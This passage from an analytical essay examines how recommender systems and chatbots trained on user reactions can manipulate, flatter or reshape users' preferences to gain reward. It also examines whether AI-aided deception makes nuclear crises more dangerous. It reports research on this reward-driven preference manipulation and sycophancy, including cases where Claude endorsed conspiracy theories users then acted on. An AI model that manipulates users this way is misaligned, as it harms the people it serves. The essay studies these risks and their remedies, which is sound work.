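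Variety is also an imperfect measure of predictability. If a hundred people each watch a different genre and nothing else, the group's viewing is varied, yet each person is easy to predict. If they all pick at random from the same ten hits, the group's viewing is narrow, but each person's next choice is hard to predict.

A randomized comparison would be better evidence, and Netflix already runs suitable ones. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes an experiment in which some members kept an older version of the recommender while others got all the improvements made in 2025. To test Russell's claim, researchers could check whether a fixed prediction model became better at predicting the choices of members with the improved version than of those with the older one. But both groups would still have a recommender, so the comparison could show only the effect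 of improving it.

Another randomized field experiment shows that a recommender can turn a brief change in behavior into a lasting one. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The recommender treated the resulting change in what users engaged with as information about their tastes and adjusted their feeds, and their engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The recommender did not start the change, since people designed the campaign. Although the platform became more engaging, this does not mean that its users became more predictable.

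Russell's mechanism is sound in theory and works in simulations, but the field evidence does not show that recommenders generally make people more predictable. There is better support for the narrower claim that recommenders can make changes in behavior persist.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is a short horizon, which keeps training from favoring changes that take many steps to increase reward, such as the reshaped taste in the video example. But the system then also ignores delayed harm, so it may choose clickbait or flattery, and it can't plan useful things that take time, such as a language course.

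After releasing a sycophantic update to GPT‑4o, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should reduce flattery that users soon tire of, but it could also reward a model for slowly changing users into people who are easier to satisfy.

A system trained with a short horizon may still end up optimized over a longer one, because companies regularly test new versions on real users and keep the ones that do best. This selection resembles the second layer of training in Krueger and colleagues' tests. If a company keeps whichever version brings the most people back after two weeks, it is in effect optimizing over two weeks, even if each version was trained to optimize only one step ahead. Han and colleagues suggest using retention and trust as future training signals, though they warn that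 retention is hard to predict.

Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from changes it had made earlier. This method worked in their small tests but failed on the simulated news site. It would also be hard for a company to use, because the company would have to keep moving users between separately trained systems, and each system would be less able to adapt to a particular person.

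Another approach is to penalize the change itself. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Carroll, Russell and two others, uses past data to predict, before a recommender is deployed, how it would change people's preferences. It then penalizes the recommender for moving those preferences outside a range considered safe. In simulations, penalized recommenders kept preferences significantly closer to that range.

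The method needs a model of how preferences produce choices, and nobody can check such a model against a person's true preferences. The size of the penalty is also hard to set. In the video example, reshaping the user's taste gains 10 clicks over 50 steps, so a penalty worth 11 clicks would prevent it. Over 100 steps the gain is 25 clicks, and the same penalty would be too small. A penalty large enough to stop every harmful change would also stop the user from discovering a kind of music he would have loved.

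Developers can instead limit which effects count as reward. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules and find a serious problem with each.

| What counts as reward | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's reaction at each moment | It can pay to make him easier to please |
| His judgment at the end | His earlier objections no longer count |
| His preferences at the start | He may be held to views he would have outgrown |
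| The preferences he would have had without the system | The system can't help him improve on them, and may still influence him badly |
| His reaction at each moment, but only if his preferences develop as they would have anyway | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
| Only his next reaction | Clickbait and flattery still pay |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
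| Only behavior that he would prefer to having no system, whatever his preferences became | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

An AI system that counts only a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change him. In one example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so the system pushes him to become one. When he comes to hate the life, the system keeps encouraging him because his new preferences don't count.

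### Telling influence from manipulation

Each of these remedies requires a decision about which changes are acceptable, and that decision can't be derived from the mathematics. If the videos that Bob first dislikes and then enjoys were about exercise instead of conspiracies, the numbers would all stay the same, yet many people would consider the influence good for him.

Secrecy is one common test for manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective hidden from the user. This definition fits a chatbot that secretly promotes a product. It fits less well for a sycophantic chatbot, which may have no objective beyond the user's approval, or for a video site, which most people know is designed to keep them watching. Open influence can also be powerful, as in the basic-income experiment.

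In experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques and, separately, how much people's beliefs and behavior change. This distinguishes failed attempts at manipulation from successful ones. But a change in behavior may be what the person wanted, as when a smoker asks for help to quit.

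Sharma and colleagues judge influence by the person's own values. They consider it a problem if the person ends up with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that don't fit what he cares about, but not merely if he follows advice or changes his habits. It is hard to find out what someone cares about from a single conversation. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that a system would need to know which preferences people want to have. It adds that it is hard to tell whether a recommender that keeps retraining on its users' behavior has learned about them or changed them.

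Asking people afterward whether they regret the influence does not solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which users had sent personal messages that Claude had drafted, and many of these users soon regretted it. In about 50 other cases, users had come to believe conspiracy theories or other distortions that Claude had endorsed, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of this second group still held these beliefs and expressed no regret.

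## Whether AI-aided steering makes crises more dangerous

A company that trains a chatbot on its users' reactions can learn from millions of people who have little reason to mislead it. A government in a crisis has one opponent, who expects tricks and may be able to attack first. The argument that AI makes such a crisis more dangerous has four premises:

1. AI improves opponent models.
2. Better opponent models make steering more reliable.
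3. States that fear being steered trust signals less.
4. Distrust makes striking first more attractive.

The last two premises do not depend on the first two. A government that believes its rival can steer it may stop trusting signals even if the rival's software is useless, so AI's reputation alone could do harm.

There is little direct evidence for or against the argument as a whole. Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the use of AI in nuclear forces is too recent for anyone to measure its effect on stability.

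### Better models and more reliable steering

The best evidence for the first premise comes from people who are easier to study than heads of government in a crisis, for whom nobody has comparable data. RAID located hidden fighters better than a human staff did, and Dezfouli and colleagues' networks learned enough about volunteers to steer them.

But a controller may not need a model of the leader. Leaders act on reports from their warning systems, which may soon rely more on software. As Horowitz notes, there are no large records of nuclear attacks, so developers would have to train an early-warning algorithm on simulated ones. A controller who built a similar simulator could use it to find attacks that the algorithm would miss. The first premise is therefore more plausible for warning systems than for the people who read their reports.

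The second premise must account for a government's many sources of information. If a controller must fool five independent sources to succeed and has a 70 percent chance of fooling each, it succeeds about 17 percent of the time. With a 90 percent chance for each, it succeeds about 59 percent of the time. A modest improvement in the model of each source can thus more than triple the chance of success.

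The target can improve too, for example by using AI to check its sources against one another. It can also feed the controller false data about itself. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) explains that collecting more data does not solve this problem, because an analyst using data of uncertain quality needs a theory of which reports to ignore, and that theory can't come from the same doubtful reports. This applies to a controller studying a wary opponent as much as to the opponent.

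A controller can also fool a government without choosing its decision. The KGB's power rating, for example, had no known response tied to it. The second premise is sound for routine decisions that a controller can watch many times, but no one has shown that it holds for a government.

### Doubting every source

In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, stated a version of the third premise at a Honolulu symposium. He said simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*. His staff had played tricks on him with AI, and he thought an outsider probably couldn't have told the difference. An unnamed US counterintelligence official predicted that "every source of information will become increasingly suspect".

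Bradley's reasoning does not lead to the fourth premise, however. He worried that leaders who doubt what is true will find it harder to act together to deter or resist an attack. If so, an aggressor might attack because it expected a slow response, not because it feared being attacked. He also credited AI with speeding up intelligence work, which makes possible some rescue missions and raids that would not have been possible a few years ago.

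Some evidence suggests that fear of fakes leads people to doubt genuine material. GovCon Wire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts* cites a 2023 study from University College Cork, which found that some people had dismissed real footage of the war in Ukraine as deepfakes. Unlike those people, intelligence analysts can compare a video with satellite images and intercepted messages.

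AI could also make leaders too trusting of its output. An article in The Cipher Brief warns that when software keeps confirming what analysts already assume, they can become certain of conclusions that rest on manipulated data. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research in which people in high-stakes work accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time, even when these were demonstrably wrong. Horowitz thinks people tend to trust a technology too much while it is new and may trust it too little later.

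A leader could make both mistakes at once, dismissing everything the opponent says while still believing his own warning software. In a crisis this would be the worst combination, because he would ignore reassurance but act on a false alarm.

### Bombers and talks: Iran in 2025

Dealings between the United States and Iran have tested the third premise in practice. The two countries held five rounds of nuclear talks in April and May 2025 and planned a sixth for 15 June, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The United States and Iran Must Overcome Four Challenges* (2025). On 13 June Israel attacked Iran with American assistance. About a week later President Donald Trump said he would take two weeks to decide whether to attack as well. American bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites two days after he said this (The Aviationist, 2025).

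The strike itself involved a traditional feint. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described it at a briefing the next morning, transcribed in Iran Watch's *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2025). Some bombers flew west over the Pacific as decoys, while seven B-2 stealth bombers flew east toward Iran with almost no radio traffic. Very few people in Washington knew of the plan. Iranian fighters did not take off, and Caine said he knew of no shots fired at the American aircraft.

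This does not prove that the decoys worked. B-2s are hard to detect, American fighters flew ahead of them, and Israel had been attacking Iran's forces for more than a week. Carnegie Endowment also reports that Iran had allegedly expected the strike and moved uranium and equipment out of the sites. If so, Iran's leaders may have recognized the danger but been wrong about the date. Caine credits aircraft, timing and secrecy and does not mention AI, so the case bears only on the last two premises.

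Whether the talks were also a cover is disputed. The Jerusalem Post reported in June 2025 that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, suspected the Americans had "just needed negotiations perhaps to cover it up". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran strikes spark accusations of bad-faith diplomatic negotiations* (2026) reports that the former American diplomat Aaron David Miller believes Trump must have known the sixth round would not take place but "continued to create the fiction" that it would.

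The opposite view, in the words of Doran's *The Ultimate Deception*, is that Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, "simply said what they meant". Trump had given Iran 60 days to reach a deal and had threatened force. The United States had also moved staff out of embassies and bases in the region before Israel attacked. But a leader can mean his deadline and still let the other side believe that nothing will happen before the next meeting. The threat would then be compellence, and only the date of the next meeting would have steered Iran.

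### What it did to later bargaining

Iranian leaders concluded that talks do not protect them. In July 2025 President Masoud Pezeshkian asked how Iran could know that Israel would not get permission to attack again "in the middle of the talks" (The National, 2025). Iran also suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

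Even so, Iran was negotiating with the United States again by early 2026. The two sides met in Geneva on 26 February and expected to meet again the following week, but on 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American officials said they had negotiated in good faith. Nate Swanson, who had worked on the 2025 talks for the State Department, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he did not think the 2026 talks were a feint, because the two sides had never been close to a deal. But after two attacks during negotiations, the suspicion that the talks were a feint was hard to dispel. Axios' *Distrust, dishonesty and Trump's elusive Iran deal* (2026) reports that during a ceasefire in April, Tehran again suspected that American diplomacy was cover for a surprise attack.

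In June 2026 both governments approved a memorandum that stopped the fighting and gave them 60 days to reach a final settlement. *What challenges could stand in the way of a final US-Iran deal?* (Spetalnick, 2026) notes that it left the hardest issues for later. The 60 days passed without a settlement. In August Press TV's *Without a binding ‘no aggression, no threat’ US guarantee* (2026), a commentary from Iran's state broadcaster, called any deal without an enforceable guarantee "a lull before another storm". Trump said in November that he did not need a deal, according to Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reports that Araghchi said on 5 December that talks were possible if Washington was serious, and that Iran wanted conditions that would prevent further attacks.

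Using diplomacy as cover, or seeming to, therefore did not end bargaining, but it probably made agreement harder, because Iran now wants protection from its negotiating partner as well as sanctions relief. However, bombing a country would damage trust even if the attacker had left the talks first, and the two sides already disagreed about uranium enrichment before the first attack. The best sign that the timing did separate harm is Pezeshkian's question, which was specifically about an attack during talks.

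The loss of inspections has also made American warning worse. In November 2026 the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran is thought to store enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association suggests that Iran could be moving some of it toward a nearby enrichment plant. Inspectors were due to visit that plant on the day Israel attacked in June 2025. They can't go in now, so the traffic is an ambiguous warning sign that someone in Washington or Jerusalem has to interpret.

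### The first-strike calculation

Distrust makes striking first more attractive when it removes a side's reasons to wait. Suppose a side loses 40 if it strikes first, 100 if it is struck, and nothing if there is peace. The expected loss from waiting is then 100 times the chance of an attack, so the side strikes if it thinks an attack is more than 40 percent likely.

In a severe crisis, the side puts the odds of an attack at even. Without further information it would strike. However, it has sensors that miss 10 percent of attacks and give a false alarm in 5 percent of cases when no attack is coming. The sensors are silent:

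P(attack given silence) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.05 / 0.525 ≈ 0.10

The side waits. Now suppose it believes that the adversary can hide 80 percent of attacks from these sensors. They would still miss a tenth of the rest, so they would stay silent before 82 percent of attacks:

P(attack given silence) = (0.5 × 0.82) / (0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.41 / 0.885 ≈ 0.46

If one side believes its adversary can hide an attack, it may strike even when its sensors show nothing, because they would give the same reading whether an attack was hidden or none was coming. The adversary may not have planned anything, and it need not have been able to hide an attack.

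| Chance of attack before checking the sensors | After silence, if the side trusts the sensors | After silence, if the adversary can hide 80 percent of attacks | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.1 percent | 0.9 percent | Waits either way |
| 20 percent | 3 percent | 18 percent | Waits either way |
| 50 percent | 10 percent | 46 percent | Strikes instead of waiting |
| 90 percent | 49 percent | 89 percent | Strikes either way |

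In calm times the effect is negligible, because a side that initially thinks an attack is 1 percent likely still puts the likelihood below 1 percent. Given the losses assumed here, doubt about the sensors changes the decision only if the side already thinks an attack is between about 44 and 86 percent likely. Few governments have ever been that worried. But the adversary may be doing the same calculation, and if it learns that the other side is close to striking, it will also think an attack is more likely.

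### Where the calculation may mislead

A side that distrusts its sensors should also distrust their alarms, and this can prevent a war. If a side initially puts the chance of an attack at 10 percent and trusts its sensors, an alarm raises its estimate to 67 percent and it strikes. If it thinks hackers could be setting off alarms in half of all cases when no attack is coming, the same alarm raises its estimate to only 17 percent and it waits. Distrust keeps the estimate closer to its starting point, so it is dangerous mainly when the starting point is already above the threshold for striking.

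Leaders may distrust silence more than an alarm, though. An attacker has an obvious reason to fake silence, while a rival that wants peace has no reason to fake an alarm that might get it attacked. A third party that wants the two to fight, however, would have a reason to fake an alarm.

The calculation also includes only two choices, striking and waiting, but a real government could disperse its aircraft and move its leaders to shelters. If this costs 5 and halves the damage from an attack, its expected cost at a 46 percent chance of attack is 28, compared with 40 for striking and 46 for waiting. The government would now strike only if it put the chance of attack above 70 percent. But the adversary may see the aircraft leave and think they are preparing to attack, which is why Perroots's decision not to raise the American alert in 1983 may have mattered.

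Iran nearly announced the fourth premise as policy. On 6 January 2026, its Defense Council said that Iran did not limit itself to reacting after an attack and would take "objective signs of threat" into account. The Strategist's *Iran is rewriting its rules of war* (2026) interprets this as a hint that Tehran might now consider waiting worse than acting first, and warns that a routine exercise or a hawkish speech could count as a sign. It attributes the change to open fighting with Israel and Iran's exposed airspace, not specifically to the failed talks.

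On 28 January Trump wrote that "a massive Armada is heading to Iran", and American forces gathered in the region for a month. Despite these very clear signs, Iran did not strike first. Perhaps it still hoped for a deal, or perhaps its own January statement was a bluff to make its enemies hesitate. A first strike would also probably have gained Iran very little against two stronger air forces. If a side would lose 95 instead of 40 by striking first, it should wait unless it is almost certain of an attack. Distrust alone does not start a war this way, because the first strike also has to protect the side that launches it.

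Horowitz argues that a nuclear power confident it could retaliate after a first strike has little reason to hurry, or to hand early warning and launch decisions to fast but unproven software. A state that doubts its forces would survive has more reason to do both. The danger is therefore greatest where at least one side has a small or vulnerable arsenal.

### How steering and uncertainty can keep the peace

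A controller can also steer an opponent toward calm. After the United States struck Iran in June 2025, Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, the largest American air base in the region. The Carnegie Endowment describes the attack as limited and announced in advance, and says Iran meant it to save face and reduce tensions. Washington brokered a ceasefire the next day. The attack worked without deceiving Trump, by giving him a reason to treat the matter as settled, though he may have wanted to stop anyway.

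Better opponent models could help with this. In 1983, American officials might have used them to foresee how Able Archer would look from Moscow, and the KGB might have learned from them that full parking lots meant little. In the first-strike calculation, such a model would lower the initial estimate of 50 percent if the adversary is peaceful and raise it if not, so better models do not calm every crisis. They also help a controller who wants to lull a victim, because honest and deceptive reassurance use the same message.

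In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, makes the most developed argument that AI deception can be good for peace. He thinks AI is unlikely to combine data from satellites, drones and other sensors well enough for an attacker to find every missile launcher and submarine. Many analysts fear that it will, since the attacker could then destroy them all at once and the victim could not retaliate. Lin sets out Geist's reasons in a review.

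One obstacle is the unreliable data already mentioned. Another is computational. Many arrangements of forces can fit the same sensor data, and in the worst case the time needed to work out the true one grows faster than any computer can keep up with. Lin adds that a typical case may be much easier, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. But an attacker that wants to destroy every launcher can't rely on an approximate answer, because the launchers it misses will fire back.

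According to Lin, most analysts leave out a third, vital point, which is that the owner of the missiles will take countermeasures. The owner knows its own forces better than the attacker does and can test these measures in simulation. Geist argues that AI would be most useful to the owner. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Karadeniz (2025) describes "fog-of-war machines", which combine deepfakes, false signals and radar deception. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, he concludes that nuclear deterrence holds because AI adds to the fog of war.

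Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an enemy has 200 warheads. If the enemy can find all the launchers, it can aim two warheads at each. If the country adds 300 decoys that the enemy can't tell from real launchers, the enemy can hit only half of the 400 objects, and about 50 launchers survive, so it would be foolish to attack.

This differs from the first-strike calculation, where an ability to hide things led to war, because the two cases involve hiding different things. When one side can hide preparations for an attack, the other thinks an attack is more likely. Hiding the forces that would retaliate increases the loss from striking first, because more missiles survive to be fired back. If that loss rises from 40 to 70, the side in the example no longer strikes when it puts the chance of an attack at 46 percent. The same AI tools could help hide both, so whether they make a crisis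 more dangerous depends on which they help hide more.

Geist's kind is probably easier because a country can spend years building decoys and checking them with its own sensors, while a large attack requires many people to do unusual things within a few days. But an attack on a few command centers might need little preparation, and a leader who fears losing contact with his forces would be less reassured to know that the launchers will survive.

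### Channels and proof

A hotline lets leaders ask about a strange signal before they act on it. It can also confirm who is calling, which matters more now that software can clone a voice, but it can't show whether the caller is honest. A government about to attack and one that wants peace would both deny planning an attack, so the denial doesn't change an estimated 46 percent chance of attack.

Reassurance works better if an attacker would find it hard to provide. Suppose a peaceful government would agree to let observers watch its bomber bases 80 percent of the time, and an attacker only 20 percent. Agreement would then lower the estimated chance that the adversary is planning to attack from 46 to 18 percent. The observers need a reporting channel the adversary can't tamper with, and both sides have to set this up before the crisis, when they have little reason to hurry.

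The right parties also have to take part. In June 2026 the United States and Iran agreed through Pakistani and Qatari mediators to set up a "de-confliction cell" to keep the fighting in Lebanon from resuming. The Week's *US, Iran to set up ‘de-confliction cell’ on Lebanon* (2026) reports that Israel's role was uncertain. Iran could receive a sincere American promise through such a cell and still not know what Israel would do.

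### More than one source of warning

Adding sensors helps less if the adversary can fool each of them. In the earlier example, the side strikes because one type of sensor would miss 82 percent of attacks. With two independent types that are equally easy to fool, the estimated probability of an attack is still 43 percent if neither detects one. A third type lowers the estimate to 39 percent, just below the threshold for striking, but raises the chance of at least one false alarm to 14 percent, from 5 percent with one sensor. Adding a single source that misses only 30 percent of attacks to the original sensor instead lowers the estimate to 21 percent.

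These figures are based on the assumption that fooling one source does not automatically fool the others. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat warn that military staffs that all rely on similar AI systems may lose the variety of judgment they need to notice deception. The same applies to warning systems that share one model, so it would be safer to keep some sources that work differently, such as inspectors or officers who read the raw data themselves.

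### Human control of nuclear weapons

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American missile attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a malfunction, and he was right. Horowitz uses the case to show what could go wrong if armed forces trusted an algorithm enough to cut the number of watch officers, or if the officers stopped questioning it. If officers accept 70 percent of mistaken warnings, the middle of the range that Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite, they will stop only three in ten.

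Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls human control necessary but insufficient. The term has no agreed definition, and no one can hold a government to a promise of human control. AI may also give commanders less time and a ready-made list of options. Kimball therefore proposes automatic "firebreaks" that would keep AI systems from taking steps toward nuclear use, regular reports on how armed forces use AI in nuclear operations, and independent audits. He also wants governments to move away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. This last change would address steering most directly, because a leader who does not have to decide within minutes can look for a second source of information.

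Human control prevents a machine from starting a war by itself, but an adversary can still steer the human. In the first-strike calculation, a person could make every decision, reason correctly from what he believed, and still attack a country that was not going to attack his. If he consulted an AI adviser, the answer might depend on which model he asked. Two of Payne's models responded differently to the same warning of a nuclear strike.

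### American and Chinese talks in 2026

The United States and China took some first steps in September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. They agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The American statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

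In November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes beyond the understanding Xi reached with President Joe Biden in November 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the new agreement would work.

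The incident channel is the more useful of the two in a crisis, provided it covers military systems. If a Chinese drone did something its commanders had not ordered, Beijing could say so before Washington treated it as the start of an attack. None of the AI leaders in Payne's games did this when an accident made their moves more violent. Washington would still have to decide whether to believe Beijing, but it would have better grounds for deciding if the two governments had already exchanged information about smaller accidents. Horowitz proposes an agreement for this purpose, modeled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. Armed forces would regularly share information about the autonomous systems they deploy.
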